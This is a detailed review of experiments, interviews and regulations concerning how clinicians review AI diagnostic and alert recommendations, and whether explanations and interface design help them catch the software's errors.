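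Experiments also give clinicians fewer ways to catch an error. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic help from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, not live consultations. Doctors with a real patient can ask another question or repeat an examination, and what they learn may expose the bad advice. Studies with written cases therefore probably overstate how often doctors miss errors when they would have made those checks. It is harder to tell how the lack of consequences affects the results, because participants may take less care when no patient can come to harm, or more care when they know that someone is scoring them.

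These experiments did not reproduce the fatigue of dismissing thousands of alerts over a year. Accepting a draft or a proposed diagnosis is the quickest way to deal with it, so tired clinicians would probably miss more errors than these studies found. Interruptive warnings are quickest to dismiss, so with those they would probably miss fewer errors but also reject more correct advice.

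## Experiments: whether explanations improve the review

Explanations are a common proposal for reducing both kinds of mistake. If clinicians can see why the software made a recommendation, they should accept more of its correct advice and less of its wrong advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) describe how this should protect a patient. A clinician who receives an unsafe recommendation reads the explanation, either spots a fault in it or finds nothing that would justify such unusual advice, and so rejects the recommendation.

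They cite two earlier experiments in which this did not happen. In one, people without clinical training followed advice more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference. The participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of good advice. In the other, clinicians used a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, and explanations did not stop them from following deliberately poor recommendations.

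### What trust ratings leave out

Researchers often ask clinicians whether an explanation made them trust the software more. Their answers cannot show whether review improved, because a good explanation of bad advice should lower trust in it.

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, clinicians accept 80 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 88 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. They would probably report more trust, and their total mistakes would fall from 15 to 11, but they would catch only 1 of the software's 10 errors instead of 5. Unless a study reports results separately for right and wrong recommendations, even an improvement in overall accuracy can hide the fact that clinicians are catching fewer of the software's errors.

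Only six of the 51 studies in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* explicitly tested safety, for instance by including wrong predictions. Two of the six found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Trust or confidence increased in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and 20 of the 22 studies that measured usefulness in practice had positive results.

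Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. In one of the stronger studies in the imaging review, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often understood them less well than they thought.

### Highlighted images from a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations using deliberately biased software. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023 at hospitals in 13 US states and used nine written cases. The software is now old, but several hundred clinicians took part, whereas the median study in the imaging review had ten clinicians.

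Jabbour and colleagues showed each clinician six AI predictions and randomized whether the predictions came with explanations that used the patient's images. Some predictions came from a sound model and others from a systematically biased one.

Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate when they saw the sound model's predictions with explanations than when they worked alone. That gain includes the benefit of the predictions themselves, so the explanations can account for only part of it. The biased model's predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not restore it.

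The explanations made the bias visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on irrelevant signs such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had good reason to discard the prediction. Perhaps so few benefited because highlighting shows which part of the image the model used, but not which feature of that part mattered. The clinician would have to work out that a coloured patch over a bone meant the model was responding to bone density, and then that bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis.

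### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Clinicians can more easily compare a dose recommendation with their own judgement, since both are numbers. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors on a simulated ward round at Imperial College London. The room had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

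Festor and colleagues reported the same experiment that Nagendran and colleagues had described the year before. Both papers have the same six patients, four explanations and ethics approval number. Festor and colleagues obtained usable eye-tracking data from 19 of their 38 doctors, and the earlier paper also covers 19 doctors. In each group of 19, 13 were men. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence about where doctors looked.

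All six patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor examined each patient and chose doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A large screen then displayed the AI's doses, and the doctor could revise their own. The doctor also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

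The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, and each doctor saw four safe and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme, such as a dramatic increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. When the researchers tested the cases on other doctors, 93% of the ratings matched the intended safe or unsafe label.

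Four explanations appeared on the screen at once:

- a sentence on how much better the model rated its chosen dose than the alternatives
- the change in short-term mortality that the model predicted if the dose changed
- the five patient measurements that had most influenced the recommendation, in order
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model during its training

| | Safe dose | Unsafe dose |
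|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Fixations on the whole AI screen | 704 | 962 |
| Fixations on an average explanation | 75 | 94 |

(A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot.)

According to the 2025 paper's summary, doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a second opinion. Doctors stopped 83% outright, or about 63 of 76. In about six cases, they neither stopped the unsafe dose nor asked for a second opinion.

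This is much better than the detection rates in the studies of drafted messages and mammograms, but the explanations may not be the reason. Every doctor saw all four explanations every time, so there is no comparison group that went without them. The doctors had also just examined the patient and chosen their own dose, which would have made an extreme recommendation stand out. Nobody hurried them, and those with eye-tracking data spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each case.

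The doctors also needed less evidence before objecting than either of the imaginary reviewers described earlier. They stopped 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones, which in signal detection terms gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of about −0.2. If they behaved the same way when only one recommendation in 20 was unsafe, they would stop six or seven safe doses for every unsafe one. That may do little harm in sepsis, where experts disagree on the best dose and the doctor's own choice may be just as good, but it would still waste much of the software's good advice.

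The eye-tracking results are less clear than the papers' summaries suggest. Doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more when the dose was unsafe, and Nagendran and colleagues attribute nearly all of the increase to the recommendation itself. Average fixations per explanation also rose by a quarter, from 75 to 94, but with 19 doctors the experiment was too small to show whether unsafe doses made doctors look more at the explanations or the rise was due to chance.

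The doctors also did not look back at the chart, the monitor or the patient more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the doctors did not investigate why the advice might be unsafe. But the doctors had studied all three only minutes earlier and may have relied on memory instead.

A flaw in the design made it harder for the explanations to help: the researchers used the same explanations for each patient's safe and unsafe doses. A doctor might have noticed that an explanation did not fit an extreme dose, but the explanations contained no other clue that something was wrong. A real system's explanation would normally change with its recommendation.

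Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and the past training cases 1.4. For all four types, the rating was unrelated to how much the doctors had looked at that type, which is another reason to be wary of ratings.

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of stopping the dose. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed an unsafe dose. The true rate is uncertain with so few cases, but reviewers on a real ward also have colleagues with opinions about the software, and those opinions can counteract the influence of an on-screen explanation.

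### Explanations that send the reviewer back to the evidence

All four of the intensive care explanations described the model. An explanation can instead direct the reviewer to evidence about the patient. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this with chest X-rays in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. All 56 participants had clinical training, but 26 were still medical students. Each participant decided whether 24 X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Every X-ray came with an AI recommendation, and six of the recommendations were wrong.

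Half the participants had a button that opened an "evidence card". The card named a region to check and the signs to look for there, such as blunting of the normally sharp angle between the ribs and the diaphragm. It gave no second diagnosis, confidence score or coloured overlay. The other participants saw the same screen without the button.

| When the advice was wrong | No card | Card available |
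|---|---|---|
| Gaze moves between advice and image | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Time looking at the image | 4.3 s | 5.1 s |
| Accepted without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The participants with the card moved their eyes between the advice and the image more often and looked at the image for longer. Both differences were statistically significant and were larger when the advice was wrong. The third row is a weaker comparison because opening the card counted as a check and only one group could open it.

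More looking did not clearly lead to better decisions. The rejection rates work out to 95 of 168 wrong recommendations with the card and 86 of 168 without it, and Han and colleagues do not treat this difference as evidence of better diagnosis. Tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question would also reject about half of the wrong advice. The researchers acknowledge that frequent eye movements can be a sign of uncertainty or a more demanding screen as well as of careful checking.

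By chance, the group with the card also included more students, 15 of 28 compared with 11 of 28 in the group without it. If students are worse at reading X-rays, the comparison may understate the card's benefit.

Still, the result is more encouraging than the one from intensive care. Participants with the card spent nearly a second longer on the original image when the advice was wrong, which independent review depends on. The task made this easier because the evidence was a single picture beside the recommendation, whereas the evidence for a deterioration score is scattered across the record.

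### Which kinds of explanation work best

The imaging review compares more kinds of explanation than any single experiment could, but its evidence is weak. It rates only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias.

Highlighting, the most common kind of explanation, often pleased clinicians without improving their diagnoses. Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to assess 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and highlighting. The gain from adding highlighting was too small to distinguish from chance, and when highlighting led surgeons to change a decision, the change was for the worse 31% of the time. In a larger experiment outside the main review, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Highlighting did not make them less reliant on wrong AI suggestions, even when the researchers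 added numerical descriptions of the suspicious area.

More detailed explanations can make clinicians' review worse. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer prediction, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians found the more detailed versions harder to understand and made less accurate diagnoses with them than with the prediction alone, but their trust did not change.

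Examples, such as similar past cases and counterfactual images (altered to change the model's answer), had more consistent results. The review suggests that they work better because the clinician has to compare them with the patient instead of passively looking at a highlighted area. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the review's conclusion implies. In the largest study of examples, by Mertes and colleagues, 118 participants preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of highlighting and reported better understanding and more trust. However, the participants were not medical experts, and ratings of satisfaction and trust cannot test safety.

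In another of the review's studies, by contrast, six clinicians saw predictions with typical examples of each category and scores for features of the image. The examples and scores raised the clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. An example can make a mistaken diagnosis look familiar, especially if the software picks only examples that support its answer.

Explanations can also use concepts clinicians already think in, such as anatomical landmarks. The best comparison comes from two studies of prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated highlighting poorly because it often marked the wrong place. In the other, seven radiologists used an interactive explanation built around clinical concepts, and their understanding and their scoring of the scans improved. The studies used different software and designs, so the type of explanation may not account for the whole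 difference. Bashir and colleagues tested similar explanations for fetal ultrasound with 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who rated them useful in about three-quarters of cases, though this rating does not measure how many errors the clinicians caught.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

Most of these experiments varied whether the advice was right, and *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also varied whether the explanation was right. The team's software recommends an insulin dose and lists the ten factors that most influenced it, including pairs of factors that act together. After the team worked with specialists to remove explanations that contradicted medical knowledge, a panel judged only 74.3% of the listed items correct in every respect, up from 52.5%.

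Eight clinicians then chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, later with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the recommended dose and its explanation. At least a week separated the rounds. The researchers measured how far each dose was from the one an expert panel chose.

| | Alone | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
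| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.5 |

He and colleagues conclude that the explained version significantly improved accuracy, which is true compared with clinicians working alone. Compared with showing the AI's dose without an explanation, adding the explanation reduced the average error by 0.12 units, which could be chance. Confidence rose more clearly. The explanation also always came last, so the clinicians may have improved partly because they were seeing each case for the third time.

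For ten cases, the researchers secretly scrambled the explanations so that they no longer made medical sense. The software's benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that the clinicians read the explanations, unlike the participants without clinical training who responded the same way to good and bad ones.

The study does not show exactly what went wrong, because the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence. The score would fall if a clinician read a nonsensical explanation, kept the right dose and felt less sure about it, even though doubt was a sensible response. The more worrying possibility is that nonsensical explanations led clinicians to abandon a good dose. A hospital that adds explanations therefore has to check them as well as the recommendations, because errors in the explanations can undermine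 correct advice.

The insulin, neurosurgery and chest X-ray experiments each compared the same AI advice with and without an explanation. All three found a small difference in favour of explanations, but none could rule out chance as the cause. Explanations may still help a little, but a hospital that relied on them to catch most of the software's mistakes would be assuming a far larger effect than any of these experiments found.

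### More checking with less reported effort

Reading explanations takes clinicians time and might make the review feel like more work. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians, including nurses and students, in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare estimates the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients, or of premature birth in twin and other multiple pregnancies. It plots the risk over successive visits, ranks the factors behind it, and adds a summary written by a language model. Clinicians can select a factor to see its history on the same graph.

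Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five from an ordinary display of the record. Some measurements covered only part of the group.

| | Ordinary record | AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Reported workload, all 16 (0–100) | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence, all 16 (1–5) | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Time per case, nine senior clinicians | 114 s | 132 s |
| Time per case, three junior clinicians | 111 s | 75 s |
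| Accuracy, five senior clinicians | 56% | 80% |
| Accuracy, three junior clinicians | 73% | 60% |

Only the changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant. The senior clinicians' extra 18 seconds per case may be due to chance. In screen recordings, they inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the juniors did, and moved between past trends and current results about four times as often. Zhu and colleagues call this "adversarial verification", meaning that the senior clinicians treated the prediction as a claim to test.

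Checking may have felt easier because AICare had already assembled the patient's history. It showed the trend on the screen, so a clinician could spend time questioning the trend rather than working it out from rows of numbers, as the ordinary record required. This fits the earlier suggestion that a review screen can help most by bringing scattered information together. The same feature could also let a junior clinician finish sooner by accepting the assembled history, but three juniors are too few to show whether that happened.

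The study cannot separate the value of the explanations from that of the prediction or the graphs, because no group saw the prediction alone. It included cases in which the model was wrong but did not report accuracy on them separately. The clinicians became more confident without becoming clearly more accurate, which would be a warning sign in a safety case.

Interviews did provide examples of explanations exposing a fault. In one case, the language model's summary listed digestive disease as a concern although the patient's record had a value of zero for it. A chief physician said that a doctor "cannot trust" a conclusion that contradicts clinical common sense. Another clinician usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, but AICare's emphasis on sodium and a hormone made her reconsider. In both cases, the explanation gave the clinician something specific to check against medical knowledge,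 which a risk score alone could not have done.

### Committing first and weighing both sides

One way for a review screen to require some independent thought is to have clinicians record their own decision before they see the software's. The intensive care simulation did this, which may partly explain why doctors stopped so many unsafe doses, although no group saw the AI's dose first for comparison. Doctors still changed at least one of their own doses in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation.

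The imaging review describes two other designs that Cabitza and colleagues tested. In a 2024 experiment, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases to compare with the patient, instead of highlighting that justified an answer after the fact. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most. The researchers call this "frictional" AI because it deliberately makes the user do some of the work. In 2025 they tested a "judicial" design, which presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, with ten clinicians. The clinicians were more accurate than with a single prediction, and their trust better matched the software's reliability.

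These two experiments produced both positive safety results in the review. They are promising, but they come from one research group and had 26 participants in total. A gain of 2.1 points is also small if each decision takes much longer, and the review does not report how long decisions took with either design.

If a design added to each review the same 18 seconds that AICare's senior users took, a clinician who reviewed 400 recommendations a month would need another two hours each month. That is about five times as long as it would take to close 400 outpatient alerts at Duke's median speed. Under that pressure, clinicians would probably start to record a token first answer or skip the opposing evidence, much as they already choose meaningless reasons when they override alerts.

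Arguing both sides has another drawback when the software is usually right. If 95% of its recommendations are correct, then 95% of the opposing arguments are against correct advice. Some reviewers will find these arguments persuasive, particularly if a language model has written them well, and so will reject good recommendations.

The extra work of committing first depends on the task. There is almost none for a drug-interaction warning that appears when the doctor signs an order, because the doctor has already chosen a drug. For a scan, the doctor has to read the whole image before seeing the software's marks, which gives up any search time the marks might have saved. For a drafted reply to a patient, the doctor would have to write the reply, making the draft pointless. A quicker version could ask the doctor to note the most serious possible cause of the patient's symptoms before opening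 the draft. That might have led more of the doctors in the message simulation to think of ketoacidosis, and it would take a few seconds instead of a few minutes.

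## Interviews and prototypes: fitting explanations to clinical work

Whether a doctor would spend even those few seconds depends on what else is happening when the draft arrives. In three studies published in 2026, researchers asked hospital clinicians what makes automated advice easy or hard to deal with. Interviews help explain why a doctor might close a warning that seemed clear to its designer, but they cannot show how many errors people miss.

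### What hospital clinicians say

Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for about half an hour each. The doctors described three experiences of alert fatigue. Sometimes they failed to notice an alert. Sometimes they recognised it from its title or layout and closed it without reading the rest. At other times they read it but lost time struggling to work out what it meant for the patient. Only this struggle consistently felt tiring. Recognising an alert at a glance felt efficient, but it is risky when two alerts look alike, and one doctor said that allergy and interaction warnings often look alike.

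An explanation could help a doctor who is struggling to interpret an alert, but not one who never noticed the alert or has already closed it.

The doctors complained about repetition, irrelevance and several alerts arriving together, with one doctor reporting up to ten in a single encounter. They seldom blamed the number of alerts by itself. They also often complained about bad timing. One doctor would open a chart with a specific goal and get a prompt to update the patient's resuscitation plan, which was not the priority at that moment. Another described holding six pieces of information in mind and forgetting two when interrupted, much as Altmann and Trafton's theory of suspended goals would predict.

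New doctors also picked up habits from colleagues and from the screen. They watched colleagues click alerts away with a sigh and concluded that alerts were a nuisance. One reasoned that a truly important alert would not have a "not now" button.

Khan and Schnipper interviewed 15 clinicians who receive alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and seven people who help to approve, design or maintain them. The sample is far from random. Four of the roughly 444 clinicians who received the first email agreed to take part, and colleagues suggested the other 11. Only one of the 15 was a senior hospital physician.

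These clinicians would tolerate false alarms about a serious danger but not about a minor one, and they thought only a serious danger should interrupt their work. They also wanted the software to take account of what they were doing at the time. A doctor rushing through admission orders is likely to click past an alert that they might read an hour later.

The people who manage the alerts said that the hospital's safety leaders feared a missing alert more than a false one, partly because they did not trust clinicians to act without a prompt. The hospital counted an alert as successful if it appeared when its rules required, so an alert that everybody closed unread could still be a success. Clinicians instead judged an alert by whether it changed a patient's care.

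But the clinicians' preferences were not entirely consistent, perhaps because people accept trade-offs in an interview that they resent on the ward. They said that sepsis alerts should catch every case, even if that meant false alarms, yet almost all of them found the existing alerts unhelpful, largely because of the false alarms.

### Preferences tested with mock-ups

Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, asked more directly about AI. They surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of whom worked in intensive care, and interviewed 11, including six nurses. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important. But among six practical features, they gave the highest score to not disrupting their work, ahead of clear recommendations and even ahead of better patient outcomes.

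Their trust depended on how ill the patient was. Three-quarters said they would trust AI advice about a stable ward patient, 47% about a deteriorating one and 44% about a critically ill patient in intensive care. Fewer than half of these clinicians would therefore trust the software about the kind of patient that deterioration alerts concern.

The 11 interviewees also compared pairs of mock alerts. Each alert recommended switching a patient's intravenous fluid from ordinary saline to a balanced salt solution, advice taken from a trial in patients with infections.

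| Version most people preferred | Alternative | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician accepts or rejects the change | Software has already changed the order, and the clinician must cancel it | 10 of 11 |
| Fuller reason, with a link to the research | Brief message | 7 of 11 |
| Clinical reasoning with no mention of AI | Message that names an AI algorithm as the source | 8 of 11 |

These are weak grounds for choosing a design. Each pair differed in several ways at once, everyone saw the pairs in the same sequence, and several of the researchers also work on the trial that supplied the alert. Darla and colleagues warn that the alerts clinicians prefer may not work best. A clinician who dislikes having an order changed automatically may still give better care with that version, or may overlook a bad change.

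The preference for a fuller reason seems to conflict with the Australian interviews, in which one doctor said he or she read alerts of about ten words most carefully. The setting may explain much of the difference, since the Emory participants looked at mock-ups on a video call, with no patient waiting. Two of them wanted both a short and a fuller reason, and one nurse asked for a short version with a link to the studies for "when I actually have time".

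The wish to omit any mention of AI is harder to accommodate. Several interviewees were tired of the term, and one thought that seeing it on every recommendation would damage trust. But a reviewer needs to know where advice came from to guess how it might be wrong. A fixed rule about drug interactions typically fails by ignoring something about the patient, whereas a learned model may have picked up an irrelevant pattern, as Jabbour and colleagues' biased model did. A small, plain label would give reviewers that information without making it prominent.

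All three groups wanted relevant advice that fitted the task in hand, but this agreement comes mostly from experience with simpler software. As far as Newton and colleagues know, their interviewees had used only rule-based alerts. The researchers caution that busy doctors might accept AI alerts as automatically as they now dismiss rule-based ones.

### When the explanation appears

Designers have tried many ways to meet these demands. For *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of research, chose 43 papers that justified their designs, and extracted 12 recurring solutions. They then discussed each one with 12 healthcare professionals. The solutions are options rather than proven remedies, because a design qualified if its makers gave a reason for it, whether or not anyone had measured its effect on errors. Fourteen interface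 designers tried the catalogue and found it useful, but no clinician used their designs to treat patients.

In one of the 12 designs, "delayed prediction", clinicians commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Nine of the 12 professionals thought it would help novices most. Three wanted an exception for emergencies, and said a high predicted risk of sepsis should appear at once. The exception is sensible, but it removes the safeguard when clinicians have the least time to reconsider.

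For less urgent advice, the Boston clinicians suggested grouping alerts to answer together, or showing them in the afternoon, when doctors write their notes. They also wanted to be able to minimise an alert and come back to it. A physician who helps design alerts described how hard it is to time them well. When a doctor is about to discharge a patient, a warning that nobody acknowledged a critical test result five days ago comes very late. Earlier in the stay would have been better, but the doctor was probably dealing with other alerts then.

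Clinicians need to see an explanation before they make the decision. A reason for changing a drug is much more useful while the doctor is choosing the drug than in a batch delivered that afternoon, after the patient has taken the first dose.

### Where the explanation sits

The explanation has to appear with the recommendation. Putting it on a screen that doctors will visit anyway would avoid an interruption, but the same Boston physician said this often fails. The hospital's EHR offers at least ten ways to look up which medicines a patient has received, so no single screen is certain to reach every doctor.

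An explanation also has to appear close to the evidence. Some of the Australian doctors' frustration came from being unable to find information. One needed six clicks to get a single answer and wished for one alert saying that all of a patient's blood tests were back.

Several designs in the catalogue address this by showing together information that clinicians would otherwise compare from memory. One puts each measurement next to its normal range. Another puts a measurement's value next to the weight the model gave it, and a third draws the patient's past and predicted course on one chart. In a variant called visual linking, the explanation and the record stay in separate panels, and selecting a factor in one highlights the matching data in the other. This keeps each panel simple, but two of the professionals said users would need some training to understand the links.

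### How much shows at first

Two of the catalogue's designs hide material until the clinician asks for it. One hides the explanation, and the other hides background facts about the model, such as the size of its training set. Three of the professionals would still want to see immediately whether the training data came from their own hospital or another well-known one.

The argument for hiding explanations is that clinicians mainly need them when they disagree with the software. If both reach the same answer, the agreement is confirmation enough, and skipping the explanation saves the clinician time.

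This works only if the clinician reached that answer independently. A doctor who sees the prediction first may agree because of automation bias, and will then have no reason to open the explanation that might have exposed a mistake. Even with an evidence card one click away, Han and colleagues' participants accepted nearly a third of the wrong advice without a recorded check. Hidden explanations therefore suit a screen that asks for the clinician's judgement first. If the prediction appears first, at least one checkable fact should appear with it.

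### Whether the reviewer can check the evidence in place

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, built a review screen for this kind of checking. A language model drafts a report on how well a patient with a long-term illness is keeping to treatment. Each section covers what happened, why it matters and what to do next, in that order, and the model must state when data are missing instead of guessing. A chart beside each passage shows the data it is based on. The doctor reads the report on a single page, corrects sentences in place, chooses a follow-up date and approves the report.

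Three doctors reviewed 24 reports and estimated that they changed 8.3% of the content on average. They also rated the drafts and the screen from 1 to 10, where 5 meant no better or worse than writing the report themselves.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Accuracy about the patient's adherence | 5.25 |
| Ease of finding information | 5.08 |
| Value of the charts | 4.96 |
| Time and effort saved | 4.79 |
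| Recommended interventions | 4.42 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the rating for finding information as strong, but on this scale it means about the same as before. The doctors also didn't feel they saved time. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox": because doctors remain responsible for what the patient reads, they check the whole report however good the draft is.

That explanation is plausible, but there are others. The doctors were new to the screen, and they rated the drafts' recommendations slightly below their own. The researchers also report the doctors' impressions of time rather than measured times. If the paradox is real, it is partly good news, because it means these doctors were reviewing the drafts properly. But a hospital that bought such software to save time might press its doctors to check less.

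The study cannot show whether charts beside the text help doctors catch mistakes, because the researchers did not plant any. A low rate of editing could mean that the drafts were good or that doctors missed errors, as they did in the simulation with drafted messages.

### Who receives it

An alert sent to a whole team may get a worse response than an alert sent to one person. An Australian doctor explained that if a message goes to everyone, "it's everyone's job", and the doctors gave such alerts low priority. They paid more attention when they were personally responsible. One doctor, who would be legally responsible for a mistake in discharge medicines, was grateful for warnings about them.

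The right recipient for an alert may not be a doctor. A Boston clinician asked why alerts about missing antiseptic wipes went to the person writing orders when a nurse could deal with them. Others suggested keeping routine daytime matters away from night staff. But the software can only direct an alert properly if it has a record of who is looking after the patient, and people who manage the hospital's alerts said the EHR's care team lists were often incomplete. An alert sent only to the wrong person could be worse than one sent to ten people who each assume somebody else will respond.

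### Confirmation steps

Designers can also make one response harder than another. Some of the Australian doctors approved of having to give a reason for overriding an important alert, because it forced them to at least skim the text. Alerts at Duke that required an answer stayed open longer, though partly because answering takes time.

In *SimClinician*, Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) appear to have found a much larger effect. Their system estimates the severity of depression and post-traumatic stress from recorded interviews, and a psychologist can accept the estimate, raise it, lower it or defer the decision. When overriding the estimate took one extra click, acceptance rose by 22.9 percentage points.

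However, no psychologists took part. The researchers generated 480,000 decisions with a program that imitates them. The program picks a response at random, according to a set of probabilities. If it picks an override whose probability is below a fixed level, a rule changes the response to acceptance. The extra click raised acceptance because the researchers had written that effect into the program, and the size of the rise depends on the numbers they chose. The reported decision times, nearly all below 0.15 seconds, also come from a computer rather than a person reading. The results are not evidence of how clinicians would behave, though the system may be useful for finding faulty buttons and missing log entries before a real trial.

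The same rise in a real trial would not necessarily be an improvement. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and a reviewer rejects six of the wrong ones and nine of the right ones. An extra click then leads the reviewer to abandon a third of all rejections.

| | No extra click | Extra click to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 85 | 90 |
| Right advice rejected | 9 | 6 |
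| Wrong advice accepted | 4 | 6 |
| Total mistakes | 13 | 12 |

Reviewers accept more recommendations and total mistakes fall, but 50% more of the software's errors get through. A hospital that relies on reviewers to catch errors should be wary of any design that makes agreeing easier than objecting. It could make both take equal effort, or require an extra step to accept advice that would be dangerous if wrong.

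### What the law requires reviewers to see

The American exemption from device regulation, with its condition of independent review, comes from a 2016 law, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of it. To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
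- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including whose data they used
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected data

The first three can go in the software or in its labelling, which includes accompanying documents, but the facts about the patient have to be part of the software's output. A developer could apparently satisfy much of the list with a manual, even if nobody opens it during a shift. The guidance also advises against information overload and recommends putting the most relevant information first, with more detail available. This is close to the layered design that the Emory nurse wanted.

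None of this is binding, and developers may use another approach if it still allows independent review. The FDA notes that some developers will need to test their screens with users to find out whether their approach does. Software that fails this condition remains a medical device under the agency's oversight, though it is not illegal.

Deterioration alerts will usually count as devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a March 2026 presentation for the agency (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), gives the example of software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician. This software fails the criterion because it supports a time-critical decision. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours fails for the same reason. One that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant can qualify for lighter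 regulatory treatment. The examples do not cover periods between one day and 90 days.

The FDA's most detailed advice on explanation is therefore for software whose users have time to read an explanation, and it leaves open what a doctor with only two seconds should see.

The European Union takes a broader approach. Article 14 of its AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article does not specify a particular kind of explanation or how much time a reviewer must have.

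The 2024 Act set 2 August 2027 as the date from which these duties apply to AI in such devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the amended law for the date in force.

### A deterioration alert for 2 seconds, 20 seconds or 2 minutes

The earlier example of a 1,000-patient ward, where 16 of the model's 80 alerts are correct, shows how these findings might fit together. One flagged patient, like the one in Brown and colleagues' study, has raised lactate, fast breathing and a fast heart rate, and is receiving added oxygen. The redesigned alert has three layers, and each should make sense to a clinician who reads no further.

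| Time available | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | "Bed 12: breathing faster, on more oxygen. Assess." Three buttons: "Going now", "Pass on", "No action" |
| 20 seconds | The four measurements, each with its time, normal range and recent trend; any important missing data; "20 in 100 patients with this alert deteriorate within a day. Ward average: 2 in 100" |
| 2 minutes | Larger charts of the four measurements, with treatments and nursing notes on the same timeline; common causes of false alerts; a short account of the model, its training data and its test results |

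Nobody has tested this design. Some of its parts are based on experiments, but others only on a remark by one or two doctors. Parts that work separately may also not work together.

The message is eight words long because of the doctor who read ten-word alerts, and because clinicians at Duke closed one-click alerts in about two seconds. It states two facts about the patient rather than saying that the patient is deteriorating, which would be wrong four times out of five. A doctor who knows that the patient has just walked back from the bathroom can immediately judge those facts against what they know, which a bare risk score wouldn't allow.

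All three buttons take one click, so that objecting is no harder than agreeing. There is no menu of reasons, because clinicians so often choose a meaningless one. Without it, the people who maintain the alert get less information, and clinicians may consider the alert less carefully than if they had to give a reason. The hospital could instead ask for reasons on a small sample of alerts.

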